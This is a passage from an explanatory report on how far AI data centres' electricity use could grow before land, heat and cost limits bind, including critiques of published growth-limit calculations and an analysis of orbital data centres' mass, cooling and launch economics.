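| Solar panels on desert that reflects 35% | 1.25 W | 2.5 W |
| Gas plants, 50% efficient | 2 W | 3.9 W |
| Nuclear plants, 33% efficient | 3 W | 5.9 W |

The solar figures slightly overstate the added heat, because clouds and air would have absorbed some of the reflected light before it escaped to space. Solar power adds the least heat in every case, but building in bright deserts, the sunniest sites, reduces its advantage over nuclear power by about 30%. All these effects are negligible at 1 TW, where even an all-nuclear supply would add only 0.006 watts per square metre.

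### How many doublings away

AI-focused data centres used at most about 155 TWh in 2025, an average of about 18 GW. The table shows how many doublings it would take to get from that level to each of the levels listed, and how many years those doublings would take at three growth rates.

| AI power use | Multiple of 2025 | Doublings | Doubling every year | Every 3 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
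| 1 TW | 57 | 5.8 | 6 years | 17 years | 58 years |
| 100 TW | 5,700 | 12.5 | 12 years | 37 years | 125 years |
| 1 PW | 57,000 | 15.8 | 16 years | 47 years | 158 years |

Electricity use at these sites grew by 50% in 2025, a rate that would double it about every 1.7 years. Doubling every three years means growing 26% a year, close to what an explosively growing economy would produce if computing took a fixed share of output and chips stopped improving. Doubling every ten years means growing 7% a year, slightly faster than the IEA expects for all data centres in the early 2030s.

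Money and construction would be the main constraints on the first six doublings of AI's power use. At 1 TW, AI would use electricity equal to 27% of world generation in 2025. Supplying it would require an enormous amount of building but stay well within the limits on land, materials and heat. Physical limits start to matter around the twelfth doubling, from 50 to 100 TW, which would add more than thirteen times the world's present electricity supply. If AI's power use doubled every three years, the twelfth doubling would happen in the early 2060s.

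Compute could grow much more than power over the same period, because chips could become perhaps 200 times as efficient before reaching their physical limits.

### Running growth rates forward

Physicists have long used compound growth to argue that energy use must level off. In 1969 the Soviet climatologist Mikhail Budyko estimated that people's waste heat would rival the energy arriving from the sun in less than two hundred years. The physicist Tom Murphy popularised a similar calculation in his blog post *Galactic-Scale Energy* (2011). He assumed growth of 2.3% a year, close to the historical rate, because it multiplies energy use by ten every century. Solar panels on all the world's land would supply about 7,000 TW, around 600 times what people used at the time. Vinding (2017) recounts in *The future of growth* that, with 2.3% annual growth, energy use would reach that amount in under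 350 years and the sun's entire output in 1,350.

Murphy's *Limits to economic growth*, a 2022 comment in *Nature Physics*, extends historical growth in energy use from 18 TW to 1,000 TW in 2200. If that growth continued, waste heat alone would bring the Earth's surface to the boiling point of water in a little over 400 years. Murphy uses the calculation to illustrate how absurd it is to extend historical growth rates blindly, not as a forecast.

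If energy use grew explosively, by 30% a year, it would multiply by ten every nine years instead of every hundred, and Murphy's 400 years would shrink to about 35. If the energy came from fuels, going from today's 0.04 watts of waste heat per square metre to 4, about the effect of doubled carbon dioxide, would take less than 18 years, well within the working life of a power station.

*Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (Abbot and Malani, 2025) tests how much Murphy's result depends on its assumptions. It replaces the boiling point with a runaway greenhouse, in which the planet can no longer shed heat fast enough to stop warming. Climate models put the threshold at 10% to 21% more sunlight, equivalent to 12 to 26 PW of added heat. At 2.3% annual growth, power use would reach that threshold in about 300 years, so Murphy's answer has the right order of magnitude. But power use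 has grown by about 2% a year largely because population grew. With a stable population and recent trends in income and efficiency, it would grow by about 0.5% a year, and the limit would be 1,500 to 2,000 years away. If income also grew a little more slowly, the world would never reach it.

The argument depends on efficiency improving at least as fast as the economy grows. At 30% growth, that looks very unlikely for anything except computing, because steel mills, trucks and robots are already far too close to their efficiency limits.

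In *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, Nachtrieb and Smith (2026) assume that AI used 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024, that its use grows by 15% a year, and that all other use grows by 2% to 3%. They conclude that AI will use as much electricity as everything else combined by about 2050. They estimate the time to reach each physical limit by dividing a fixed number for that limit by the growth rate, and find that 15% growth would bring the Earth to the boiling point in 67 years.

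Several of these steps are weak. The 1.5% share covers all data centres, most of which were not running AI. At the stated growth rates, the crossover comes in the late 2050s. The 67-year figure comes from applying 15% growth to all the world's energy use from the first year, although data centres use only a tiny part of it. Starting from their actual share would add about 40 years. In the paper's simulation, which treats the two kinds of demand separately, solar panels cover the planet around 2100.

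The larger problem is that the calculation leaves out how the data centres would be paid for. Suppose they used as much electricity as everyone else combined in the late 2050s and were still growing by 15% a year. At $40 billion per new gigawatt and $5 billion a year for upkeep, they would cost about $100 trillion a year, even if they ran at full power all the time. That would be about a third of world output if the economy grew by 3% a year. Data centres could reach that share of electricity use in an explosively growing economy, but other electricity use would then also grow much faster than 3%. Nachtrieb and Smith acknowledge that rising energy prices, better chips and a shortage of training data could slow AI's growth. They call collecting solar power in space the obvious next step, and Smith works for the rocket company Blue Origin.

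Some limits are even more remote. Karnofsky, in *This Can't Go On*, calculates that 2% economic growth for another 8,200 years would require several economies the size of today's for every atom in the galaxy. An economy that doubled every year would reach the same size in about 250 years. Growth has to slow eventually, and Vinding thinks the growth rate may already have peaked, since the world economy grew faster in the 1960s than it does now. But this limit is too distant to help estimate how much electricity people will need in 2045.

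### Data centres in orbit

Satellites could in principle avoid grid queues, planning hearings, land use and waste heat on Earth. In a dawn–dusk orbit, which follows the line between day and night, panels stay in sunlight almost all the time and receive 1,361 watts per square metre, while a sunny site on the ground averages about 200. Abbot and Malani note that moving energy use into space would remove the heat limit, since the heat would never reach the Earth's surface. This works only if the computing happens in orbit, because power beamed down would end up as heat on Earth.

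Cooling is hard in space because there is no air or water to carry heat away. A satellite can only radiate its heat, and a panel at room temperature gives off about 460 watts per square metre from each side. Hotter radiators can be much smaller, but chips fail if they get too hot.

Turyshev (2026), of NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, calculates in *Orbital Data Centers* that a satellite supplying one megawatt to its computers would need 5,640 square metres of solar panels and 2,500 square metres of radiators. The whole spacecraft would weigh 34 to 59 kilograms per kilowatt of computing power. Turyshev puts the cost of power, cooling and buildings for a data centre on the ground at $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, a satellite could match that only if building and launching it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. Launch alone now costs about $3,400 per kilogram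 on SpaceX's Falcon 9.

Free sunlight closes little of this gap. A one-kilowatt load running for five years uses about $4,400 of electricity at ten cents a kilowatt-hour, so avoiding that expense saves only about $110 per kilogram of satellite. Chips also become obsolete after several years, and upgrading them in orbit requires a new satellite, while a building on the ground can house several generations. Turyshev therefore expects the first orbital data centres to process data that satellites collect themselves, or to work inside communications networks. General computing for customers on the ground would need very cheap launches, long-lived satellites and tasks that send little data back and forth.

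Lighter designs would help. *Reduced-Mass Orbital AI Inference via Integrated Solar, Compute, and Radiator Panels* (2026) proposes placing the chips between a layer of solar cells and a radiator, so that each panel of one to four square metres powers and cools its own chips. *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* (Bargatin, Jin and colleagues, 2025) proposes stringing computers and panels along a tether to supply 2 to 20 megawatts.

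Launching also takes energy. A Falcon 9 burns about 150 tonnes of kerosene to lift roughly 20 tonnes, or about 330 MJ per kilogram. At 40 kilograms per kilowatt, the fuel alone comes to about 13 MJ per watt, about fifteen times what Binder's entire ground system would need. The launched system would take at least five months to generate that much energy. That would still allow very fast growth, but an economy trying to double every few months would do better to build on the ground.

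Companies plan to put far more computing into orbit than they have so far. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (Marcy, 2026) lists applications made in early 2026 to the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses satellites' radio use. SpaceX asked to launch up to one million satellites and described adding 100 GW of AI computing a year. The start-up Starcloud applied for up to 88,000 satellites and Blue Origin for 51,600. Google has proposed its first launches for as early as 2027. The Chinese company Adaspace put 12 satellites into orbit in 2025, the first of a planned 2,800.

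At Turyshev's weights, 100 GW would require launching about 4 million tonnes a year. That would take about 110 flights a day by rockets carrying 100 tonnes each, roughly what SpaceX is designing its Starship to lift.

Marcy is mainly concerned about how an orbital station would change the view of the sky. He calculates that a 5 GW station would need a square of panels about four kilometres across, which would look nearly as wide as the Moon and shine brighter than Venus around dusk and dawn. SpaceX plans many much smaller satellites, so his calculation doesn't describe that proposal well. His warning about debris applies to both designs, because more than a million fragments between one and ten centimetres wide are already in low Earth orbit, and each collision adds more.
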